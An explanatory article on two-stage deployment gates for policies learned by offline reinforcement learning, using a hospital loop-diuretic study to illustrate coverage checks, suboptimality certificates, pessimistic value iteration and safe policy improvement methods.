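# Two-stage deployment gates for policies learned from logged data: coverage checks and suboptimality certificates

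## Learning a policy from logged data and deciding whether to deploy it

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. Hospitals, transit operators and factories already keep such records, and few would let an untried program experiment on patients or passengers. The program produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, and someone must then decide whether to deploy it. A two-stage deployment gate is a procedure for making that decision. The operator first checks whether the records hold enough evidence about the kind of policy in question, and lets the program optimise only if they do. The operator then computes an upper limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one, and deploys it only if that limit is small enough.

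### A hospital with treatment records

Doctors give loop diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys shed water, to patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs, but they vary a good deal in when they start and stop them. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for this choice learned from 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital. The researchers used the stays from 2015 to 2018 for learning and the 6,805 stays from 2019 for testing.

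The *state* is the description of the patient on which a decision rests. Here the researchers turned vital signs, laboratory values, past treatment and the like into 243 numbers per day, and grouped the results into 60 states. The *action* is to give the drug that day or not. One hospital stay is an *episode*, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps in an episode. The study covers the first eight days of a stay and adds up rewards over at most ten steps, each a day long except the first two. A patient who leaves alive earns the policy a reward of 100, a patient who dies earns it −100, and nothing in between counts. The *return* is the total reward of one episode, and the *value* of a policy is its expected return. If a share m of patients die, then, leaving aside a small discount on later days,

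V = 100(1 − m) − 100m = 100 − 200m.

Two points of value are therefore worth one death per hundred stays.

The *behaviour policy* is how the doctors in the records chose treatments. Because doctors differ, it is expressed as the proportion of times they chose each treatment in a given state. In one of the 60 states, they gave the drug on 454 of 1,326 patient-days in 2019, whereas the learned policy always gives it. A learned policy being considered for deployment is called the *candidate policy*. Lee and colleagues estimate that 6.22% of patients die under the behaviour policy, a value of 87.56, and that 5.70% would die under the candidate policy, a value of about 88.6.

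*Suboptimality* compares the candidate with something else, the best policy there is. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, an introduction to the theory of offline learning, defines it as

suboptimality = V★ − V(π̂),

where V★ is the value of the best policy and π̂ is the candidate. Suppose the best possible diuretic rule would bring deaths down to 5.0%, for a value of 90. The candidate would then have a suboptimality of 1.4, and the doctors 2.4. But the 5.0% is invented. Nobody knows the real figure, which is why a limit on suboptimality is harder to come by than a comparison with current practice. A policy can beat the doctors comfortably and still be a long way from the best.

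### Why this is harder than prediction

A program that predicts which patients will die is easy to check by hiding the 2019 outcomes from it and comparing its predictions with them. A policy can't be checked this way, because the records show only what followed the treatment the doctor chose. The diuretic policy leaves the choice to the doctor in 36 states and makes its own recommendation in the other 24. Those 24 states account for 21,759 patient-days in the 2019 records, and on 3,858 of them the policy would have chosen differently from the doctor. A different treatment on Monday can also put the patient in a different state on Tuesday, so the problem carries over to later days.

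*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, describes the task as answering "what if" questions and traces the difficulty to two causes. The first is that a new policy visits new states, as in the Monday and Tuesday case. The second, which is easier to miss, is maximising over estimated values. Suppose that in one state doctors used treatment A 2,000 times and 94% of the patients lived, for an estimated value of 88. They used treatment B four times and all four patients lived, for an estimated value of 100. A program that picks the higher estimate picks B. Yet if B's true survival rate is 90%, all four patients would live about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In ordinary prediction, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but an optimiser searches all the states and actions for high estimates and so selects the overestimates.

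In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes the same two kinds of generalisation. The issue for a predictor is whether it stays accurate in a new population, while for a policy it is whether the model stays accurate on the states that arise once the policy has changed what people do.

*Off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced, is a partial remedy. The usual method gives more weight to past episodes in which the recorded actions resemble what the candidate would have done. Lee and colleagues got their 5.70% this way. Weighting reduces the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted episodes that the data are worth. For the 6,805 test stays, it was about 3,168. The evidence is thinnest where the policy proposes something new. For the 2,152 stays that passed through a state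 where the candidate goes against the majority of doctors, the effective sample size was about 550, or a quarter of the actual number.

### Two ways a good score can mislead

The treatment B example is a case of overconfident improvement from narrow data: the optimiser finds an apparent gain in a corner of the records where almost nothing happened, and there is too little there to contradict it. Lee and colleagues ran into something close to this when they took their method apart. They removed the step that leaves the choice to doctors in states where the drug seems to matter little. After that, no policy they trained had an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation data. The policies had moved so far from what doctors did that the records could no longer be a guide to their value. (Lee and colleagues themselves call this overfitting. It fits either description.)

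A policy can also fit the dataset but fail on new cases, even where data are plentiful. In another test, Lee and colleagues kept the deference to doctors but selected the policy using a single split of the development data and a single way of grouping patients into states. The worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.46% on the 2019 patients, against 6.22% for the doctors, and beat the doctors in only about a fifth of the resampled test sets. Nothing in its selection on the development data had suggested that it might do worse. The interval around 7.46% runs from 4.93% to 10.76%, however, so the policy may not have been worse than the doctors.

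Researchers can test a policy more directly in a simulator, where they can run it and observe the results. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* describes such a trial in a virtual clinic. Researchers who work with medical records commonly average measurements over blocks of time, such as four hours, which can hide a dangerous swing in blood sugar. Policies trained on averaged data did worse when they ran at natural, unpredictable decision times. Standard retrospective evaluation did not detect this and overestimated their performance. The diuretic study uses blocks of about 24 hours, and Lee and colleagues had no reliable simulator to check for the same effect.

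### The two-stage rule

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a gate for each of these failures. In outline:

1. Measure *coverage*, meaning how well the logged data represent the states and actions the policy would visit. The result is pass, warn or abstain.
2. Optimise only after a pass.
3. Compute a *suboptimality certificate* for the candidate: a number U, calculated from data, such that V★ − V(π̂) ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ.
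4. Deploy only if U ≤ ε, where ε is the largest shortfall the operator will accept.

On the hospital's scale, setting ε = 2 would mean accepting one more death per hundred stays than under the best policy. The hospital has to make that choice, because it can't be derived from statistics.

If the coverage gate returns a warning or an abstention, Steier advises against trying to improve the policy from these data. The operator can still use off-policy evaluation to estimate an interval for the value of a particular policy, which is easier because it needs data only along that policy's path. If more data can be collected, collection should focus on the areas with poor coverage. The operator can also move the candidate closer to the behaviour policy, for example by leaving 36 states to the doctors, which gives up some of the possible gain in return for better coverage. Meanwhile, the hospital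 continues to treat patients as before.

A refusal at the certificate gate means that coverage was adequate but U came out above ε. Steier's remedies are more data, a better class of functions for estimating values, or another optimisation method. The candidate may still be good, since U is only an upper limit and can be loose, but the current policy stays in place.

The diuretic study sets a minimum effective sample size, which roughly corresponds to the coverage gate, but it has no suboptimality certificate. It reports a reduction in mortality of 0.52 percentage points relative to the doctors over the whole test set, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.05. Steier advises collecting more data or keeping the current policy when the interval overlaps the value of current practice. Lee and colleagues similarly treat retrospective evaluation as a preliminary step for finding policies that deserve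 a prospective study.

Steier describes the coverage gate as a test of whether to attempt improvement at all, but the coverage procedure takes a candidate policy as an input, so someone must already have produced one. In the survey's gridworld example, learning comes first. An operator can work around this problem by testing coverage with a rough provisional policy and repeating the test on the final one.

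Checking the training data does not ensure that the learned policy will stay within a safety budget. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) certifies the make-up of the training set before learning begins, but training runs on one benchmark task ended with median costs of 54 and 14 against a budget of 25. It certifies the finished policy by running it and counting the episodes that go over budget, which an offline setting may not permit. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a gate for industrial process control, can deploy the policy, reject it or abstain, and it hands control to a conventional controller whenever it abstains. It relies on validated simulators, which most hospitals do not have.

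The two-stage proposal comes from a survey by Steier, an independent researcher. The survey is dated 3 October 2025, appeared online in March 2026, and mostly reviews theory from 2018 to 2025. The gates belong to a practical chapter whose procedures Steier calls "not new theorems but practical operationalizations of the theory". The combination therefore has no proof of its own. Any guarantee has to come from its parts, and it holds only where the operator meets their conditions. The survey introduces no new datasets or code, and Steier releases no audited tools for estimating coverage or computing certificates. Zhao supports the ordering, arguing that in healthcare, coverage checks must come before optimisation, not afterwards in a list of limitations.

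### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" means

PAC in Steier's title stands for "probably approximately correct". A learning algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, after at most N(ε, δ) episodes, it outputs a policy whose suboptimality is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. A PAC guarantee applies to an algorithm and can be stated before seeing any data, whereas a certificate applies to one policy and includes a number computed from the data. The probability has the same meaning in both.

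The probability in the certificate's guarantee refers to random variation in the data. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the hospital could collect new records 1,000 times, learning a policy and computing a certificate each time. On average, the true suboptimality would exceed the certificate in at most 50 of those repetitions. The hospital actually does this only once, and that one bound either holds or fails, so 95% is not the chance that it holds. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes the same point about confidence intervals in general. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found this misreading in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

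The difference matters for a gate because only the policies that pass are deployed. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use the procedure once with δ = 0.05, and in 900 of them the candidate falls short by more than ε. A bad candidate passes only if its certificate is wrong, so on average at most 45 of the 900 pass. Suppose the gate also passes 50 of the 100 good candidates and rejects the rest because their bounds are loose. If 45 bad candidates pass, 95 hospitals deploy a policy, and nearly half of those policies miss the tolerance even though every certificate met its stated error rate. δ limits the share of all uses that end in a bad deployment, but the share of bad policies among those deployed also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with.

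The probability is also valid only if the assumptions behind the calculation are true. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* reports a value of 1.94 for a learned steroid policy in one intensive-care database (95% interval 1.91 to 1.96), against 1.84 for the doctors (1.82 to 1.87). These intervals are narrow and do not overlap. They come from fitting a value function to the records, and if doctors chose treatments partly on signs that nobody wrote down, the intervals can be just as narrow around the wrong numbers. More records of the same kind would narrow the intervals further but would not correct this error.

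In the 5% of cases where the certificate is wrong, the true shortfall may be slightly above U or many times larger, because δ limits only how often the bound fails. Value is also an average over episodes, so a policy can meet the tolerance across all patients while doing worse than the doctors for some group, such as patients with failing kidneys.

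## Data coverage and overconfident improvement

The theory of offline learning expresses coverage as a ratio of two probabilities. The *occupancy* of a policy, dₕ(s, a), is the probability that an episode under that policy is in state s at step h and takes action a there. The data have an occupancy too, μₕ(s, a), which is that of the behaviour policy. The *concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between them:

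C = max over h, s and a of dₕ(s, a) / μₕ(s, a).

If the policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes in that state, C is infinite.

### Coverage in a two-day example

Suppose every patient stays two days and starts in the same state. Doctors treat 10% of patients on day 1. By day 2, 80% of the treated patients and 50% of the others have improved. Doctors then treat 20% of those who are still ill and 10% of those who have improved. The candidate policy treats everyone on day 1 and only those still ill on day 2.

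| Day | State and action | Data | Candidate | Ratio | Largest ratio for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | admitted, treat | 0.100 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | admitted, wait | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | improved, treat | 0.053 | 0 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 2 | improved, wait | 0.477 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | ill, treat | 0.094 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | ill, wait | 0.376 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

The candidate's coefficient is 10, so 1,000 logged stays contain, on average, at least as many examples of each of its decisions as 100 stays under the candidate would.

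The occupancy ratio for treating ill patients on day 2 is only 2.1, but the sequence of being treated, staying ill and being treated again is 50 times as likely under the candidate as under the doctors (1 / (0.1 × 0.2)). The occupancy ratio is much lower because it also counts patients who were ill on day 2 without having been treated on day 1. Counting them is valid only if the state describes everything that affects what happens next. If patients who stay ill despite treatment are harder to treat, the other patients' outcomes are poor evidence about them.

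*Single-policy coverage* means that C is finite for one particular policy, and *all-policy coverage* means that one finite limit on C holds for every policy. In the example, the all-policy coefficient of 15.1 comes from treating patients who have already improved, which few sensible policies would do. If the doctors had never treated such patients, the all-policy coefficient would be infinite and the candidate's would still be 10. Che points out that collecting data evenly over all states and actions achieves all-policy coverage, but with a coefficient that grows with the number of states.

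Suboptimality guarantees that require the data to cover only a single policy usually require coverage of the best policy. An operator can estimate the coverage coefficient of the candidate policy, but not of the best policy, because the best policy is unknown.

*Feature coverage* is a weaker condition. When there are too many states to treat separately, a program describes each state and action by a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), and estimates values as a weighted sum of those numbers. Feature coverage requires the data to vary in every direction of this d-dimensional space (formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ must stay above a positive number). For instance, if older patients always received high doses, the records would lie along a line, and no regression could separate the effect of age from that of dose.

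### Which assumptions are enough

Besides coverage, the theory requires assumptions about the function class, the set of value functions that the program can represent. *Realizability* means that the class contains the true value function, either of the best policy or of every policy. *Bellman completeness* means that applying a Bellman update to any function in the class produces a function that is also in the class. The update estimates an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. A *linear MDP* is a problem in which both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

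Che's tutorial collects results on which combinations suffice, meaning that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, the horizon, the number of actions and 1/ε, regardless of the number of states.

| Function class | Coverage | Form of the data | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman complete, contains the best policy's values | none | any | No |
| Contains every policy's values | none | from a policy | No |
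| Contains every policy's values | features | any | No |
| Contains every policy's values | all policies | any | No |
| Contains every policy's values (linear) | all policies | whole episodes | Yes |
| Bellman complete | all policies | any | Yes |
| Linear MDP | one policy | from a policy | Yes |
| Linear and Bellman complete, with deterministic linear rewards | one policy | any | Yes |
| Contains one policy's values | one policy | from a policy | No |

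Feature coverage and realizability are enough for ordinary prediction, but some offline learning problems satisfy both and still require on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With 20 features and ten steps, that is ten billion samples.

The fourth row is more surprising because the failure occurs even with all-policy coverage. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, construct a family of problems with two actions, a class of only two value functions and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. With fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, any algorithm falls short of the best policy on some member of the family by a fixed fraction of the largest possible return. The cause is *over-coverage*, meaning that the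 data include states no policy can reach. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose records include times when someone had put it on a shelf. The algorithm can't tell such records from relevant ones, and they distort its estimate of how the environment behaves.

The diuretic study has 60 states, so S^(1/3) is about 4 and the result is harmless there. It matters when the states are raw measurements and S has no practical limit. The coverage coefficient of 16 is well below 30, the level under which Steier considers coverage reasonable, so a good coefficient doesn't prove that the data can identify a good policy.

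Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data that do come from policies, which seems to contradict the "Yes" in the fifth row. The results differ because their algorithm receives single transitions, with no record of which ones belong to the same episode. With whole episodes, a program can add up the observed rewards over several steps, so it relies less on its own estimates of later values. (Linearity doesn't explain the difference, because any class of two functions is linear if the functions themselves serve as features.) Hospitals do keep whole episodes. But "enough" data in the table means on the order of C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² episodes, or about 10¹⁵ for C = H = d = 10 and ε = 1, which is far from practical. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient.

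Bellman completeness is an awkward assumption to rely on because a richer function class can violate it more severely, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) explains. A larger class is more likely to contain the true values, but it must also contain the result of applying the Bellman operator to each added function. Steier's remedy for a poor fit, a richer class, can therefore satisfy realizability but break Bellman completeness.

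In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q★-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that completeness and coverage of the best policy are not enough when the class isn't linear, a case the table leaves open. In their construction, the first decision is between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and leads to group A, a large set of states. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ and leads to group B. The only final action that appears in the data gives a reward of 1 after group B and 0 after group A. The data cover the best policy with a coefficient of at most 2.

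A learner must find out which first action leads to group B. It can compare the immediate rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or wait until the same intermediate state appears in two records, which takes about √S. With Δ = 0.01 and a vast number of states, it needs around 10,000 samples. Until then it can only guess, which loses about half a point on average out of a possible 1.5, even though the immediate rewards barely differ. Liu and colleagues extend the construction to whole episodes, and the difficulty remains for long horizons.

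### How optimisation turns thin data into overconfidence

In the earlier hospital example, a single rarely tried treatment misled the optimiser. When there are many such treatments, the optimiser can choose a terrible one. Suppose the standard treatment again has 2,000 records and a value of 88. Doctors also tried 20 alternatives on four patients each, and every alternative actually kills half the patients who receive it, for a value of 0. The chance that all four patients survive a given alternative is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9375²⁰, or 72%. The optimiser then estimates that alternative's value at 100 and recommends it, predicting a gain of 12 points when the switch would actually lose 88. With 50 alternatives, the chance of this error rises to 96%.

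Every estimate in this example is correct on average. The bias comes from taking the maximum:

E[max over a of Q̂(a)] ≥ max over a of E[Q̂(a)],

where Q̂(a) is the estimated value of action a. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the problem *spurious correlation*, because the choice of action and the error in its estimate come from the same data. If someone had fixed the choice without looking at the data, the errors would average out to zero.

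The size of the bias depends mainly on how often each action was tried. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and each outcome has random noise with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages about 2.5 if each action was tried once and about 0.13 if each was tried 400 times.

In problems with several steps, the bias spreads to earlier decisions. The program works backwards from the last step using the Bellman equation,

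Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Each maximum on the right feeds into the estimates for the step before.

Suppose that on day 1 doctors send patients to ward A or ward B, and there are 2,000 records of each choice. Ward A offers only a standard treatment worth 88. Ward B offers a standard treatment worth 80 and the 20 deadly alternatives, with four records each. In 72% of datasets, the program assigns ward B a value of 100 and sends everyone there. A sample count for day 1 would not reveal the problem, because both ward choices have ample data.

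The errors also accumulate. If every state has ten equally worthless actions, each tried four times with the same noise as before, taking the maximum adds about 0.77 to the estimated value at the last step. The estimate at the step before includes that 0.77 and adds at least as much again. After ten steps, the program estimates a return of at least about 7.7, although every policy earns 0. The accumulation can be much worse with linear features, where Che describes errors that grow from order √d at the last step to order d^(H/2) at the first. More data don't reduce the part of that error that comes from values the class can't represent.

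In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) observed the effect in a 5 × 5 gridworld. The agent tries to reach the opposite corner but moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The behaviour policy scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They drew a dataset, learned a policy from it and scored that policy in the true environment, and repeated this 100,000 times. Ordinary batch learning beat the behaviour policy on average, but it often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the learner relied on those few samples when choosing its policy.

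They then collected the data with a policy that moved at random. The same learner in the same gridworld was safe from 100 episodes onwards. This is good evidence that the earlier failures came from poor coverage rather than a lack of data.

### Pessimistic value iteration

*Pessimism* lowers each estimate by an amount that reflects how uncertain it is. Suppose that the error in Q̂(a) is at most Γ(a) for every action, and that the program picks the action â with the highest Q̂(a) − Γ(a). If a★ is the best action, then

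Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a★) − Γ(a★) ≥ Q(a★) − 2Γ(a★).

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because â has the highest penalised estimate. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action. The penalties on the other actions do not appear in this bound, so it doesn't matter how badly the data cover bad actions.

In the example with 20 deadly alternatives, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a suitable penalty of 200√(ln(42/δ)/(2n)) for an action tried n times. With δ = 0.05, this is about 8 for the standard treatment and 183 for each alternative. Subtracting the penalty lowers the lucky alternative's estimate from 100 to −83 and the standard treatment's from 88 to 80, so the program keeps the standard treatment.

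Jin and colleagues extend the idea to many steps in an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. Starting at the last step, it

1. estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state for every state and action;
2. subtracts the penalty Γₕ(s, a);
3. cuts the result off below 0 and above the largest return still possible;
4. picks the action with the highest result in each state, and passes that value back to the step before.

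If the penalties cover all the estimation errors at once with probability at least 1 − δ, then with the same probability

V★ − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σₕ E★[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where E★ is the average over the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

For a linear MDP, the penalty is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data. The penalty is small in directions where the data are plentiful. With one feature for each state-action pair, it reduces to β/√(n + 1). If the data cover the best policy's path, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better, apart from factors of d and H.

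The guarantee holds at any level of data coverage, provided that the recorded rewards and next states have the same distribution as in the true problem, given the recorded state and action. Doctors can break this condition by acting on signs they don't record.

With a finite number of states, the amount of data needed grows in a known way as coverage gets worse. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cui and Du, 2022) gives the best possible rate as H³SC★/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms, where C★ is the best policy's concentrability coefficient. A coefficient ten times larger therefore requires ten times as much data. If the best action in each state beats the next best by a clear margin, the dependence on accuracy improves from 1/ε² to 1/ε. It can't improve further in general, because a state that both the doctors and the best policy reach with probability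 around ε is too rare to learn about.

Pessimism is harder to apply than these results suggest. The formula for β contains an unspecified constant, so practitioners must tune the penalty. Laroche and colleagues tested a method that penalises rarely observed actions, and it worked well on average with a penalty parameter of 0.003. At 0.002 or below, the method behaved like ordinary batch learning. At 0.004 or above, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. Even at 0.003, some runs on small datasets were catastrophic.

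Methods can also be pessimistic in more than one way. Suppose two models fit the data. Policies A, B and C earn 10, 0 and 6 under the first model, and 0, 9 and 6 under the second. One approach chooses the policy with the best worst case, which is C, since it earns 6 under either model. Another approach, common in methods that estimate the best policy's values directly, picks the model whose best policy earns least and then follows that policy. Here it picks the second model and follows B, which earns nothing if the first model is true. Liu and colleagues show that this second approach can be far from optimal.

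### Copying the behaviour policy where data are thin

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), by Laroche and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a sample count. The operator sets a threshold N∧. If a state-action pair appears fewer than N∧ times in the data, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the behaviour policy. It gives the remaining probability in each state to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough samples.

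Suppose the behaviour policy chooses four actions with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the actions appear 500, 300, 12 and 4 times in the data, and N∧ is 20. The new policy keeps the probabilities of the two rare actions at 0.15 and 0.05 and puts the remaining 0.80 on the better of the other two.

The theorem behind SPIBB says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least the behaviour policy's value minus ζ, where

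ζ = (4Vmax / (1 − γ)) √((2/N∧) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − (estimated gain).

Here A is the number of actions, Vmax is the largest possible return, and γ is a discount on later rewards. For the gridworld, with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, Vmax = 1, δ = 0.05 and N∧ = 20, the first term is about 128. Returns there lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million samples of each state-action pair that the policy is free to change.

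The practical case for SPIBB therefore rests on experiments. In the gridworld, SPIBB's average score over its worst 1% of runs matched or exceeded the behaviour policy's score, apart from slight shortfalls with a low threshold and only ten episodes of data. In randomly generated problems with a very good behaviour policy, SPIBB was the only method tested that stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a bad behaviour policy and little data, ordinary batch learning did better than SPIBB, which kept copying bad decisions. Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network in a simulated helicopter task, where it did better than the behaviour policy, while an ordinary deep learner did worse on average.

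In the later *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) try to get more out of the same data by pooling samples from different states when the same unknown probability governs them. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. They also remove actions that can't be optimal whatever the probabilities are. Pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in a gridworld and in a rock-paper-scissors game, with 1,024 random seeds per experiment.

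With pooling, a wrong estimate affects many states at once, and in three of the five environments some runs performed worse than the behaviour policy, by a larger margin than with standard SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses were within the allowed ζ. But ζ was about 2,895 in a taxi-driving task and 41 in rock-paper-scissors (19 with a higher threshold), so staying within it is weak evidence of safety. Raising the threshold reduced the losses and kept most of the saving in data.

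SPIBB also assumes that the behaviour policy is safe to fall back on. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method uses the data to put an interval around each transition probability, computes the worst-case risk of reaching a dangerous state, and forbids actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. This ban, called a shield, also applies to the behaviour policy.

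The tests covered four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs each. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs, at every dataset size.

The shield needs a list of dangerous states and a map of which transitions are possible. On small datasets, these two inputs probably provide most of the protection. The interval's margin is √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)), where n is the number of samples and δ′ is the share of the failure probability given to one transition. If a total failure probability of 0.1 is split evenly over more than 20 transitions, three samples give a margin greater than 1, so the interval includes every possible probability.

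### Whether pessimism makes a coverage gate redundant

A separate coverage check may seem unnecessary if a pessimistic optimiser already avoids thin data. Jin and colleagues' bound holds without any coverage condition, and Che states the same kind of bound relative to any policy that the data cover. The optimiser can use whatever good evidence exists, and a gate that forbids optimisation would waste that evidence.

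But a pessimistic optimiser doesn't indicate when it has failed to find an improvement. Suppose one of the 20 alternatives in the earlier example saves every patient. Its penalised estimate is still −83, and the program still recommends the standard treatment, just as it does when all the alternatives are deadly. The bound on the shortfall rises from about 16 to 367, on a scale that spans only 200 points, but computing it requires knowing which action is best.

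The same thing happens with a full policy in the frozen-lake benchmark. On small datasets, Galesloot and colleagues' shielded methods learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal. This is good for safety, but an operator who saw only the finished policy might think it was the best available.

Pessimistic methods can return a policy worse than the behaviour policy. SPIBB falls back on the behaviour policy by design, but pessimistic value iteration does not. If the penalties in some state are larger than all the estimates, the cut-off sets every action's value there to 0, and the choice between them is arbitrary. In Laroche and colleagues' gridworld, a robust method that planned for the worst model consistent with the data stayed in the middle of the grid and did worse than ordinary batch learning.

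A penalty for thin data also doesn't help when the function class is wrong. Steier notes that the resulting bias doesn't show up as uncertainty where data are plentiful, so the program can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

Operators therefore still need a coverage check, because it can show whether a policy resembles current practice because there is nothing better or because the data are too limited. There is less reason to forbid optimisation when the check fails. Running a pessimistic optimiser harms nobody until someone deploys the result, and SPIBB provides part of the missing information by identifying the states and actions where it copied the behaviour policy. If these account for 90% of the decisions the new policy would make, the operator knows that the data left little room for improvement.

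## How the coverage gate works, and what it misses

Steier's coverage gate, Algorithm 2 in the survey, takes the logged data, a candidate policy, a constant λ for the leverage scores and a ceiling w_max for the weights. It compares the candidate's visits with the logged ones at each step of the episode, and passes the candidate only if three measurements meet their thresholds at every step.

### Turning a classifier into importance weights

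The concentrability coefficient compares two occupancies, but an operator can't observe the candidate's, because the candidate has never run. Algorithm 2 gets around this with a simulation. For each step h, the operator must:

1. Run the candidate in a model of the environment learned from the logged data, and keep the states and actions it visits at step h.
2. Mix these simulated rows with the logged rows from the same step, and train a classifier (logistic regression) to tell them apart.
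3. Convert the classifier's output for each logged row into an importance weight.
4. Clip the weights, which means replacing any weight above w_max with w_max.
5. Compute the effective sample size, the 99th percentile of the weights and the largest weight.
6. Compute leverage scores from the features of the logged rows.

The conversion in step 3 follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the classifier's probability that a row is simulated, then

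w = p / (1 − p) × (number of logged rows / number of simulated rows).

In the two-day example, doctors treat 10% of patients on day 1 and the candidate treats everyone. With 1,000 logged and 1,000 simulated stays, 100 logged patients and 1,000 simulated ones receive treatment. A good classifier gives these rows p = 1,000/1,100, so w = 10, which matches the ratio of occupancies. The 900 untreated logged rows get a weight of 0. The effective sample size (ESS) is then

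ESS = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (100 × 10²) = 100.

Steier advises cross-fitting every model in this procedure. The operator splits the data into parts, fits the model on some parts, computes weights on the part left out, and rotates until every row has a weight. Without this, a flexible classifier can memorise individual training rows, and its probabilities then no longer describe the two distributions. In hospital data, all of a patient's rows need to go into the same part.

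Cross-fitting doesn't help if the classifier is too weak. Suppose doctors give a drug to young and old patients, the candidate gives it to the middle-aged, and both groups have the same average age. Logistic regression on age can't separate them, so it returns p = 0.5 for everyone. Every weight is then 1 and the ESS equals the number of rows, so the coverage score is perfect even though the classifier can't tell the groups apart. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026) warns about this pattern in a related use of weights, and recommends checking whether the weighted data match the target population on each recorded variable. In this example, comparing age bands would show that the weighted records still contain no middle-aged patients on the drug.

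The learned model is also a weak point, because it is fitted to the data whose coverage is in doubt. If the candidate policy chooses an action that isn't in the logs, the model has to extrapolate what happens next. It may predict that those patients will move to ordinary states that appear often in the data, and the later steps will then look well covered.

### The pass rule

| Measurement, at every step | To pass | Steier's reason |
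|---|---|---|
| ESS | at least 200 | A smaller sample is usually too small for a reliable value estimate at moderate ε |
| 99th percentile of the weights | at most 30 | Above this, a few rows dominate the estimate |
| 95th percentile of the leverage scores | at most 0.5 | Above this, many rows stand almost alone in their direction of feature space |

Steier describes the thresholds as practical defaults rather than theoretical cut-offs, and recommends stricter ones where more is at stake. If any test fails, the result is "warn or abstain", and Algorithm 2 doesn't specify which. Elsewhere in the survey, Steier suggests caution when the estimated coverage coefficient is between 30 and 100, and abstention above 100, but gives no default for w_max.

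The ESS cutoff of 200 has precedents in healthcare research. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, considered only policies with an ESS of at least 200 on validation data from about 3,000 sepsis patients. They used a cutoff of 30 for a simple pole-balancing task. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) also uses 200 for sepsis.

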